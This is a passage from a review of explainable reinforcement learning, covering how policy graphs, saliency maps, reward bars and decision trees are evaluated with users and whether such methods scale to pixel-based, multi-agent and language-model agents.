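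Their feature rankings, calculated from gradients, nevertheless differed. Fuel came second for some networks and third for others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranged from second to fourth. The differences were not drastic, since all 21 networks listed in the paper had the same features in first and fifth place.

Gross and colleagues conclude that explanations are "underdetermined", because the same behaviour can have different, equally valid explanations. This is true of behaviour but not necessarily of networks. A gradient measures how a network would respond to a slightly different input, and two networks can respond differently to inputs that never occur during the task. Both rankings can therefore be correct, each for a different network. Shapley values for behaviour, weighted by visits, would be the same for all 82, because they depend only on what the taxi does in each state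 it visits and how often it visits that state.

Gross and colleagues gave more jobs to five networks that had behaved identically despite their different rankings, and the networks now performed differently. With seven jobs, two always failed, one succeeded 18% of the time, one succeeded 94% of the time, and one always succeeded.

### A common test

Gross and colleagues suggest that changed conditions could offer an objective way to judge explanations, and this could become a common test for all four kinds. Researchers would choose a set of changes in advance, such as new starting states, a failed sensor or a different environment. They would use each explanation to forecast what the agent will do and where it will end up, then run the agent and score the forecasts. Comparing the scores with those of a simple baseline, such as assuming that the agent behaves as it did in the log, would show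 how much the explanation improves the forecasts.

Two changes to the robot's task show how such a test would distinguish between the explanations. The first starts the robot at position 1 with a low battery. The one-split tree correctly predicts that the robot will charge, while the copy that always drives forward at position 1 fails. The equal-weight Shapley values also pass, since they imply that the battery level can affect the action. The visit-weighted values give no prediction, because they contain no information about a state that the robot never visits in the original task.

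The second change is a worse battery that runs low after 90% of forward moves instead of 50%. The robot now needs $3 + 2 \times 0.9 = 4.8$ steps on average. Both policy graphs still imply 4, because their probabilities combine the policy with the old battery's behavior. The tree still gives the right action in every state, and anyone who knows how the new battery behaves can use it to calculate the 4.8 steps. Without a model of the environment, the tree alone isn't enough to predict the number of steps, but the graphs still give a roughly correct estimate.

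A contrastive explanation would have to predict where two agents will behave differently after the change. The split on battery does this well, since the trained and careless robots still behave differently exactly when the battery is low. A direction of risk should predict that moving the agent in that direction makes a failure more likely. Atrey and colleagues applied the same principle to saliency maps by moving the tunnel in Breakout and changing the score in Amidar.

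The result would still depend on which changes the researchers choose, so the changes should suit the explanation's purpose. An engineer who is about to replace the battery needs different forecasts from one who is about to move the starting point. The test also requires a simulator or a safe place to run the agent, so it can't be used on patients in intensive care.

Gross and colleagues showed that networks with different feature rankings can fail at different points, but they did not test whether the rankings could have predicted which taxis would fail.

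## Whether people understand agents better with these explanations

A graph or a tree can match an agent's behavior in every state and still be incomprehensible to the person reading it. Only an experiment with people can show whether they understand it, and most researchers don't run one. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers included a user study.

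Some experiments ask people to predict the agent's next action, while others ask them to choose the better of two agents or to name an agent's goal. Many also ask people how satisfied or confident they feel, but the answers often don't match how well people did on the tasks.

### Reading a policy graph

McCalmon and colleagues tested their CAPS graphs, which have a short description on every node, on 120 English-speaking online workers in North America. The workers didn't need to know anything about machine learning. They saw a single frame from Mountain Car, along with a CAPS graph, one of two rival graphs or no graph. Those with a graph said which node matched the frame, and everyone predicted which of three actions the agent would take next. The researchers chose three frames by hand, showing the car on the left slope, at the bottom and on the right slope.

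In the headline result, people identified both the state and the action correctly 80% of the time with CAPS, compared with 10% with the next best graph. Those figures cover only the 20 answers in each group that took the longest. The table shows the results for all answers.

| Graph shown | Answers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
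| Zahavy and colleagues' | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

CAPS is still far ahead, at 70% to 16%. Leaving out careless workers is reasonable, but the 20 slowest answers make up 43% of the CAPS group and 61% of the group without a graph, so the filter was not equally strict across groups.

Without a graph, workers chose the right action in only one of 33 answers (3%), while guessing would have produced about 11 right answers (33%). They probably expected the car to accelerate straight up the hill, which its engine is too weak to do. The task is therefore a good test of whether a graph can correct a wrong belief, but 3% is a misleading baseline. With Topin and Veloso's graph, 28% of answers were right, which is no better than chance. The graph may only have made people doubt their first idea.

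A more serious problem with the comparison is that only the CAPS graph had sentences on it. Zahavy and colleagues' graph had pictures, and Topin and Veloso's nodes had no labels, which probably explains why almost nobody could match a frame to one of them. The study is good evidence that people need labels, but it can't show that CAPS groups states better than its rivals or that the arrows helped. A plain list of the same sentences, each with the agent's usual action next to it, might have worked just as well.

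The second question was also easier than it looks, because McCalmon and colleagues revealed the right node before asking about the action. In about eight of the ten CAPS answers where people chose the wrong node, they then chose the right action. People only had to find the node and read off the action. They didn't have to follow a path through the graph, although the main argument for drawing a graph is that it shows where the agent goes.

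Shefin and colleagues asked harder questions about agents under attack. They recruited 270 students and online participants, 30 for each combination of three explanations and three safety mechanisms. The explanations were estimates of risk and reward at single moments, a plain CAPS graph, and the team's own xSRL graph, which combines the other two. Participants said what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

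| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| CAPS graph | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| xSRL graph | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The last column averages Shefin and colleagues' results for the three safety mechanisms. They conclude that the combined explanation works best, but it did no better than the plain graph for unprotected agents and slightly worse for picking the safer agent. It led by less than four points for protected agents, and there is no significance test for this lead in the main text. The 40.2% they report for CAPS with one safety mechanism also seems to be a misprint, since it would have to be about 67.8% to match their reported average.

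A larger gap in the design is that every group received an explanation. Participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so they may have been able to tell from the videos alone whether the agent would succeed and which agent was safer.

### Explaining causes

Madumal and colleagues tested whether explanations helped 120 online participants predict an agent's actions in new situations. Participants first watched five short clips of the agent playing a simplified StarCraft II. One of the four groups received no explanations, while the other three could ask why the agent took an action or didn't take another. Of these three, one received causal explanations, one received a more detailed version of them, and one learned only which variables an action was likely to increase. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted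 the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so the maximum score was 16 and always answering "I don't know" would earn 8.

The average score was 10.9 with standard causal explanations, 10.2 with detailed causal explanations, 9.0 with the relevant variables and 8.5 with no explanation. The standard causal explanations were significantly better than the relevant variables or no explanation, but the detailed ones were not. Hardly anyone chose "I don't know", so the scores correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with standard causal explanations and 4.2 with no explanation.

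That is a modest gain, but it doesn't seem to come from memory alone. People did only slightly worse on the half of the new clips that required them to combine causes from different explanations. But the explanations may have taught people about StarCraft as much as about this agent, because a person drew the arrows of the causal graph in advance from knowledge of the game. A comparison group that received a short lesson on the game instead would help separate the two effects.

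Zhang and colleagues tested causal graphs whose arrows were found by an algorithm. Eight experts, who had each played strategy games for more than seven years, predicted what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS, sometimes with a causal graph of the present situation and sometimes with SHAP values for its features. All eight predictions made with the graph were right, compared with four of eight made with SHAP values, even though the experts could look back at earlier moments only when they had the SHAP values. Sixteen predictions are too few to rule out luck, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

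Even these experts needed some help with the graphs. One was puzzled by a pair of arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the other's numbers. The experimenter had to explain that the arrows showed a trade-off in production, not a contradiction.

### Marked pixels and itemised rewards

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars. The bars come from reward decomposition, which estimates separately how much reward an action will bring from each source. For example, a driving agent might expect an action to earn more reward for speed than for staying in the right lane. The 124 participants received maps, bars, both or neither, and the researchers scored how well each person understood the agent.

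People who saw both the saliency maps and the bars did significantly better than people who saw neither. The bars are the more likely reason, because participants who saw them scored significantly higher than those who didn't. The gain from saliency maps was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 experiment in which Huber, Weitz and colleagues combined saliency maps with HIGHLIGHTS clips of an agent's most important moments. People found the maps hard to interpret, and the maps did little to improve their understanding of the agent.

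Septon and colleagues therefore tried reward bars instead, with 127 people for a driving task and 159 for Pac-Man. The agents had different priorities, and participants had to say which of two rewards an agent valued more, or whether it valued them equally. Only some participants saw the bars, and the scenes were chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random.

Bars improved people's answers in both tasks, while HIGHLIGHTS scenes helped only in Pac-Man. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars brought no significant gain overall, but it may help when an agent's priorities are close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People identified its preference 55% of the time with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, and 44% of the time with bars and random scenes. Without bars, they were right 26% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS and 18% with random scenes, both below the 33% expected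 from guessing.

The bars had an advantage in this test, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants were asked which reward the agent values, and the bars come close to showing the answer. The format also differed, since people with bars saw still images while the others watched videos. Bars might be much less useful for predicting where an agent will end up.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) reports a better result for saliency maps. Its method, SARFA, aims to mark only what matters to the particular action, and in a human study on chess its maps were easier to interpret than earlier ones. But a map that improves on other maps can still tell people little, and SARFA did badly when Towers and colleagues compared it with other kinds of explanation.

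### Naming an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers showed 100 online participants game situations with an explanation and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each kind of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

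| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map (SARFA) | 22.5% |

The two forward-looking explanations did best, which fits Topin and Veloso's argument that people need to see how an agent behaves over time. But the reward summary's lead came from a single goal. Only the agent trained to lose a life had negative expected rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign, and 50.5% did. For the other three goals, people's accuracy with the reward summary was close to chance.

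When people were shown saliency maps, their most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently infer the wrong goal from a map because the features they expect to matter for a goal differ from those the network uses. Atrey and colleagues criticised researchers for a similar mistake, and members of the public made it easily in this experiment.

The videos may have helped more as demonstrations than as explanations, since participants were more or less watching the agent play. Comparing these participants with a group that saw ordinary clips of the game would show whether choosing a similar situation made any difference. Some participants also found the instructions or the explanations confusing, and the agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly.

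### Choosing between agents

Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare three agents, two at a time, and pick the better one. The agents played Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. One group saw clips of moments where the two agents disagreed, and the other saw separate HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent. The group that saw the disagreements chose correctly significantly more often for all three pairs.

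Some people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive. Amitai and Amir suspect they got this impression from one clip in which its frog leaps between logs. Their own method had a similar problem in a second experiment, in which 45 people judged the priorities of driving agents. In some clips, an agent trained to keep its distance happened to have an empty lane, so it could drive fast and looked less careful than the agent it was being contrasted with. The disagreement clips were significantly better in only one comparison in that experiment.

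A summary of five clips is a small sample, so one odd clip can determine what people conclude. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) found that showing only good moments or only bad ones gave people wrong expectations of an agent, while clips of both common and rare situations gave them a more accurate picture. A policy graph is less vulnerable to this problem because its arrows are based on every recorded move.

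### Feeling informed

How much people like an explanation is a poor guide to how much they learn from it. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) compared policy summaries written by a language model with HIGHLIGHTS videos. The 192 participants first rated both kinds of summary for an agent that has to find a key and unlock a door. They rated the text higher on every scale, and 75.5% preferred it. Each participant then received summaries of only one kind and had to identify which of three videos showed the summarized agent. Both groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. For one agent, people who read the text were nevertheless significantly more confident.

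Some participants said they liked the text because it explained why the agent turned when it did. But the language model had only a written log of what the agent observed and did, so any reasons in the text were guesses. The text mostly described the agents' behavior accurately. Six researchers who watched the agents endorsed about 82% of its points, counting partial agreement as half. All the experts who judged one summary rejected its claim that the agent frequently checks for walls.

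The same split between performance and opinion appears in most of the experiments that measured both:

| Study | What people did better with | What people felt |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | Causal explanations | More satisfied on some scales, but no significant change in trust or in how well they felt they understood |
| Amitai and Amir | Disagreement clips | No significant difference in confidence or satisfaction |
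| Septon and colleagues | Reward bars | No difference in the driving task, slightly higher ratings in Pac-Man |
| Admoni and colleagues | Neither kind of summary | Strong preference for text |

Towers and colleagues' participants named the right goal nearly twice as often with the videos as with the description of the next action, but they rated their understanding almost the same (3.56 out of 5 with the videos and 3.50 with the description). With saliency maps, people were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers, but only 24% of those answers were right. A developer who relies on asking users whether an explanation helped could therefore easily choose a less effective one.

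Higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because some agents don't deserve it. Sequeira and Gervasio describe a 2018 experiment in which Huang and colleagues tested whether seeing an agent's critical states helps people match their trust to its ability. People saw the critical states of two Pong agents, one of which had trained for much longer, and said whether they trusted each agent and when they would take over from it. Huang and colleagues found that seeing the critical states helped.

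### A test for all four approaches

These experiments cover the four approaches very unevenly. They tested policy graphs and saliency maps directly, but the tests of policy graphs did not isolate the graph's own contribution. Davoodi and Komeili's experiments did not test whether people could use a direction of risk to anticipate or prevent a failure. The favourable evidence for contrastive explanations comes from video clips, not from Bewley and colleagues' graphs.

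For policy extraction, the closest evidence is Narayanan and colleagues' study of contrastive explanations, in which people usually predicted an agent's moves correctly from a small decision tree. All of their trees were much smaller than VIPER's tree for Atari Pong. Towers and colleagues also list Silva and colleagues' work on trees among the studies that asked people to predict an agent's next action. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses decision trees distilled from agents, participants read sentences about a simulated rescue team. They judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful, and predicted the agent's next move. Collecting both judgments and predictions for the same explanation is a good way to separate opinion from understanding, but the study tested sentences, so it doesn't show whether people can read a tree.

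A study that settled this question would explain the same agents in all four ways, each to a different group of people. It would need one control group with no explanation and another that watches the agent for as long as the other groups spend on their explanations. Every format should describe states in the same words, so that a graph doesn't do better just because the other formats lack labels. The researchers would also need to set their rules for excluding answers before the study begins.

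The questions should require more than reading off the next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) suggests asking for the next several actions, the action the agent considers worst, or its goal. People could also make predictions for changed conditions, as in the common test proposed earlier, and try to find a fault planted by the researchers. In a similar task in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 70 people, 37 of them with explanations, had to identify what in an agent's surroundings caused its mistake. Asking for a confidence rating with every answer would show which explanations make people sure of things that are false.

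If each person answered one question, such a study would need about 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% correct. Asking each person many questions would reduce that number, but a study with groups of 30, like the xSRL study, can reliably detect only very large differences on a single question.

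## Whether the methods work on large agents

Most of the agents in these experiments take between two and a few dozen numbers as input. A large agent may act on camera images, share a task with eight other agents, or be a language model that processes thousands of lines of text. Whether a method can explain such an agent depends first on what the method requires.

| Method | Needs from the agent | Also needs | States and actions | Cost or limit |
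|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topin and Veloso's policy graph | Deterministic policy, value function | Log of moves | Yes-or-no features, discrete actions | About 268 million sampled moves in the largest test |
| CAPS | Policy, value function | A few hundred steps of behaviour, predicates from a person | Continuous or discrete states, discrete actions | Quick to build, but can have hundreds of nodes |
| Saliency map by blurring | Network's output for altered screens | Nothing | Images | One run of the network per patch |
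| Exact Shapley values | Policy or value function | How often the agent visits each state | Discrete features | Work doubles with each added feature |
| Direction of risk | Nothing | Log with fatal states marked, actionable features | Numerical features, no actions | Compares logged states with a growing set of nodes |
| VIPER | Network's actions and action values | Simulator with rewards, plus a model of the dynamics for proofs about whole runs | Numerical features, mainly discrete actions | Long proofs can run out of memory |
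| Contrastive abstraction | Nothing | Log that labels each move with its policy | Numerical features, no actions | Tries every candidate cut on every feature |

Every method except the saliency map needs features that mean something to a person, as the fourth column shows. This requirement is harder to meet than those for running time or access. Running time is seldom the main obstacle to drawing a graph. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, graphs adapted from CAPS took less than a second for 100 episodes. Access isn't always an obstacle either, since a developer could apply the two methods that need only a log to an agent whose network is secret.

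### What goes wrong with pixels

An Atari agent typically receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Davoodi and Komeili's method groups states by distance, but the distance between two screens has little to do with what is happening in the game. Suppose a white 2-by-2-pixel ball moves across a black screen, with black as 0 and white as 1. Whether the ball moves 3 pixels or 60, eight pixels change, and the distance between the old and new screens is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. Brightening the black background by 0.05 gives a larger distance, 4.2, even though nothing in the game has changed.

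Distances also become more alike as the number of features grows. For random points with $d$ features between 0 and 1, the average distance is about $\sqrt{d/6}$, while the standard deviation stays near 0.24. The standard deviation is therefore 12% of the average with the walking robot's 24 features, but about 0.35% with 28,224 pixels. With that many pixels, raising the threshold from slightly below the average to slightly above it would change the result from merging almost nothing to merging almost everything. Real screens are far from random, so the effect is weaker, but choosing $\epsilon$ is still much harder than for joint angles.

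Decision trees also have trouble with pixels, even though they don't use distance. A split on the ball's horizontal position can rule out half the screen, but a split on one pixel only shows whether the ball is at that spot, so finding a small ball could take thousands of tests.

Splits that combine several features can make a tree smaller if the features are already meaningful. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) adds one hand-made feature to a control task, an angle plus a multiple of its rate of change. This keeps the tree to seven levels. *ORCAID* (2026) learns splits on weighted sums of features and puts a linear formula for each action dimension in every leaf, so it can copy continuous actions. Neither approach would help much with raw pixels, because a weighted sum of thousands of pixels is hard to interpret.

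The number of groups can also grow quickly. Splitting each of 24 features in two produces nearly 17 million groups. An agent visits only some of them, but Davoodi and Komeili's graph for the walking robot still had about 150,000 nodes. Bewley and colleagues keep their graphs small by penalizing extra abstract states, but this leaves out some of the differences between policies.

### Learning the features first

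If the input has no meaningful features, a network can learn some for a readable policy to use. Qian and colleagues reduce each set of Atari frames to 16 numbers and train a decision tree to choose the same actions as the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees for two agents earned almost exactly the same return as the agents themselves. In Road Runner, they earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the agents' returns. A small tree can therefore play about as well as a large network if another network processes the images first.

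Nobody knows what the 16 numbers represent. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the tree checks whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, then whether feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 at most 20.08, and chooses action 7. A person can follow every step without learning whether the agent is chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost. Qian and colleagues leave interpreting the features to future work. A proof about the tree would cover only the step from the 16 numbers to the action, not the network that produces the numbers.

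*Prism* (2026) goes further by giving the policy a single concept instead of a list of numbers. It trains an agent, sorts the network's internal representations into clusters, and trains a new policy whose only input is the current cluster. In principle, this policy could be written as a table with one row per cluster. *Prism* applies the method to Go on a 7 by 7 board, where every position in a cluster receives the same probabilities for each move. A person can read the table but still has to work out what the positions in a cluster have in common.

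Starting from recognisable objects avoids this problem, but the agent may still use them badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested Atari agents that receive objects or object masks instead of raw pixels. These agents coped better with changes in a game's appearance, but when its dynamics changed, some still relied on shortcuts they had learned in the original game. This is a reason to use objects in explanations, because a shortcut such as "follow the enemy's paddle" is far easier to spot in a rule about objects than in one about feature 13.

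### Generating the situation the agent expected

Some agents learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. This can serve as the transition model in place of one built from a log. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh et al.) uses a world model to explain DreamerV3, an agent that learns from images.

They add a reverse world model, which generates the situation before an action from the situation after it. It trains alongside the ordinary model on the same experience in reverse order, without the rewards. The explanation then takes three steps:

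1. The user names the action they expected.
2. The ordinary world model predicts where that action would have led.
3. The reverse model generates an earlier situation from which the action would have led there, and shows it as an image.

The user compares this image with the real scene. For example, if the agent walks past the stove because someone has moved it, the image may show the stove in its old place. Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen, where people found the cause of the agent's mistake in 65% of cases with the images and 27% without them.

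The test suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent on one fixed layout, so the generated situation was usually close to that layout. A picture of the original kitchen might have helped people just as much, but no group received one. The study measured whether people found the cause, but not how often the agent would take the expected action in the generated situation. Measuring this would be simple and would show whether the image is faithful to the policy.

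World models can be inaccurate about situations the agent rarely visited, and Singh and colleagues note that they tend to forget dynamics that don't matter to the policy. Even an accurate model may not show what would have happened in the original event. The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes an ordinary simulation from a true counterfactual, which has to keep the hidden conditions of that event. Suppose a robot turned left and a pedestrian stepped out. A simulation of a right turn might include a different pedestrian, and the user couldn't tell whether the turn or the pedestrian changed the outcome.

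In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train world models that start from what happened and predict only how a different action would have changed it. They found these models easier to learn when the environment is harder to predict than the effects of the agent's actions. They use the models to train agents, but explaining a single decision requires the same kind of prediction.

### Summaries in words

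Admoni and colleagues use a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to summarise the agent's experience. A program called a captioner first turns each observation and action into a sentence. GPT-4 Turbo then receives the captions from 50 episodes and describes the agent's general behaviour. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers generate ten summaries, convert them into vectors that represent their meaning, and select the one whose vector is fifth closest to the average. This avoids both vague and overly specific summaries, but it doesn't select for accuracy.

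The method was tested on seven agents in small grid worlds. The summaries covered about 81% of the points that experts made after watching the same agents, counting partial matches as half. For an agent that could see only nearby squares, the summary described moving forward until it met an obstacle, then turning, and keeping to the right-hand wall. For an agent that acted at random, the summary described unstructured behaviour and did not attribute a plan to the agent.

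This approach depends on the captioner. In a grid world, a few rules can describe every object exactly, but a robot with a camera would need a vision model, whose mistakes would end up in the summary. The length of the log is also a constraint. Fifty episodes of the best key-finding agent contain only about 1,000 steps, fewer than many agents take in a single run. Larger context windows help, but the language model is more likely to miss something rare in a longer log. A developer could check each sentence of the summary by counting, for example, how often the agent turns right at a wall.

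### Teams of agents

Adding agents multiplies the number of possible situations. If each of nine robots can be in ten places, the team has a billion possible arrangements. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* covers teams in which each agent decides for itself from what it can see nearby. A 2022 method by the same researchers builds policy graphs for teams under central control, where one joint policy has access to all the information.

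The newer method ignores positions and records only the order in which the team completes its tasks. It produces a diagram in which each node is a task, labelled with the agents that did it, and an arrow means that one task came before another. The program adds each agent's sequence of tasks in turn, merges tasks that agents completed together, and removes redundant arrows. Suppose one robot clears a door, another puts out a fire, and the two then lift a beam together. The diagram shows that clearing the door and putting out the fire both came before lifting the beam, but not which of those two came first.

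For a single episode, the diagram provably contains every agent's full sequence and never contradicts it. It stays small even with nine agents or 19 tasks. In a study with 20 people, participants answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the diagrams and 3.1 with one CAPS-style graph per agent.

The diagrams are much less compact as a summary of the whole policy. The researchers suggest showing the most frequent diagram, but in a rescue scenario with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams. They also generate sentences about when a team performs a task, using "must" for definite conditions and "may" for uncertain ones. For four warehouse robots with 19 tasks, the sentence had no definite conditions and 153 uncertain ones. It reflects how loosely the robots coordinate, but nobody could use it to predict what they will do.

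### Agents built on language models

The most capable agents that act over many steps are now language models trained partly with reinforcement learning. Such an agent searches the web, edits a file or runs a program, then reads the result and chooses its next step. Its state includes everything it has read and written so far, so it hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice, and any useful state-transition graph has to merge states.

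*Back to the Definition* (2026), which uses graphs to train agents, merges states if their text is identical or similar enough in meaning. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) uses actions instead of states as nodes, because the true state is hard to estimate from what the agent observes.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, use the simplest rule. They reduce each message to a type of activity, such as "search" or "edit", and merge all the points in the logs that follow the same activity. Across 12 public datasets, the resulting graphs had only 7 to 43 states and took about a tenth of a second or less to build. They could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs.

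The graph is small because it merges steps that happened at different times. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs its code, both searches become one node. The graph then includes a path where the agent runs the code straight after the first search, which never happened. Zahavy and colleagues' maze had the same problem, because the outward and return journeys shared nodes.

Cho and colleagues also built one graph from the logs of four language models, and it replayed every model's runs perfectly. They take this as evidence that the tools and tasks shape the agents' behaviour more than the model does. But a graph that pools four sets of logs contains nearly every move any of the models made, so perfect replay is close to guaranteed. The overlap between the models' separate graphs, which shared 80% to 92% of their main transitions, is better evidence. The pooled graph works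 as an environment graph, but even with this overlap, a policy graph would have to show how often each model makes each move, which replay doesn't measure.

The graphs also helped predict failure. On one set of customer-service tasks, a classifier rated a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. The classifier also used message lengths and error rates, so this result isn't due to the graph alone. In a closer comparison on coding tasks, graph-based features scored 0.813 and features of the plain sequence of steps scored 0.793. A live monitor for the same coding agent did slightly worse on one standard measure than flagging every run as a failure, which scored well because 84% of the runs failed.

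Graphs have been more useful for correcting agents during a run. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, turned 4,000 runs of coding agents into graphs, with a node for each distinct action, labelled by its purpose (finding the fault, repairing it or checking the repair). Failed runs had larger graphs with more returns to earlier actions. They then reran 86 tasks on which an agent had repeatedly had such problems, using a program that built the graph during the run, warned the agent and sometimes took it back to an earlier step. The problems disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and the rate of solved tasks rose by an average of 11.9%. This is stronger evidence that a graph can improve an agent than the work of Zahavy and colleagues, who had only flagged bad games. A simple detector for repeated commands might have produced some of the same gain.

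*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) also reports that the logs average 35,664 lines, while the graphs average about 35 nodes, each linked to the original text. But each graph describes only one run. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters millions of steps from many runs by meaning, so that developers can study the moves between clusters. Dar warns that long text is hard to cluster and that old clusters may not suit an agent whose behaviour has changed.

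*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a graph of an agent's strategy. A language model sorts the actions and observations of a security-testing agent into categories. A learning algorithm then merges points in the logs only if what follows them is statistically similar, so the same action can appear in several nodes if what follows it depends on the agent's history. This addresses the weakness in Cho and colleagues' graphs but requires more data. One graph has 57 nodes and comes from 20 runs of at most 20 steps, which is at most about seven steps per node, so its probabilities are rough.

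To make that graph readable, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues kept only the shortest paths to success, which left seven states. They cut another graph from 41 states to seven by dropping unlikely moves and merging loops, but acknowledge that this can hide an important step. They also used the full graphs to guide smaller language models one step at a time. One model's successes rose from 1 to 23 out of 60 attempts. The graphs therefore contain useful information about the task, although the guidance also discouraged repetition and detected dead ends, which may account for some of the gain. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested whether the graphs help people understand the agent better.

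### A language model's decisions as rules

Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, extracted rules from a language model that supervises a simulated warehouse robot. Every two seconds, the model received a report with about forty named fields, such as how long the robot had been still, and chose an action, such as waiting, finding a new route or calling a person. When the model gave the same answer in more than one episode, that answer became a trusted rule in a decision tree.

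They then replayed each episode without the intervention to see whether it had been necessary. Early on, the model had the robot wait for every pedestrian in its path. The replays showed that waiting usually made no difference or caused a delay, although it had looked successful because the robot always got moving again. The program therefore dropped the rule.

The final trees had about 30 rules. On 20 new layouts, they handled an average of 18.3 correctly, compared with 16.3 for the language model and 18 for rules written by experts. A tree lookup took 6 microseconds, while a call to the language model took about 1.5 seconds.

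This shows that a short set of rules can replace a language model in a narrow task. The rules don't explain the model, since some of its behaviors were deliberately left out. The task also had named fields and a short list of possible actions, which an agent that writes software doesn't have.

Studies of language-model agents are still far from producing a readable policy, because their graphs record which kinds of action follow one another but mostly leave out the text that determines the choice. Liu and colleagues exclude the agent's written reasoning because pieces of it are hard to tell apart. These studies compare different models, or successful runs with failed ones, but they don't follow one model through reinforcement learning to explain how its behaviour changed. Bewley and colleagues' method would suit a comparison of the same model at different stages of training if someone could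 supply meaningful features.

### Small tasks and important ones

Critics can reasonably say that the methods work only on small control tasks. A network that nobody can interpret still has to process image inputs, and explanations of language model agents cover only the agent's log or a narrow part of its job.

The best reply is that many dangerous machines involve only small control tasks, so a method that can't handle Atari screens may still be what an engineer needs. A controller for a motor or a compressor acts on a short list of readings with known meanings, and engineers often have equations for how the machine responds. Even in a complicated robot, one important decision can follow a readable rule, as in Ceder and colleagues' work.

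But a small state does not guarantee that a controller can be proved safe. Cart-pole has four features, and König and colleagues still could not prove any of their trees safe for 200 steps. If a camera supplies the readings, a proof about the controller also depends on the camera software working correctly.

A convincing result for control would be a readable policy that performs as well as the network it replaces on a machine in actual use, with a proof that covers a full run and realistic sensor errors. If researchers kept failing to achieve this on machines with only a few dozen sensor readings, the reply to the critics would be much weaker.

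The common test of forecasts under changed conditions would be decisive for language-model agents. Researchers could remove a tool, change the instructions or install a newer version of the model, then use an explanation to forecast where the agent will fail. They could compare those forecasts with ones from Cho and colleagues' simple graph and from a language model given the same logs. If the explanation gave more accurate forecasts than both and was short enough for a person to use, it would show that these methods can work on large agents.
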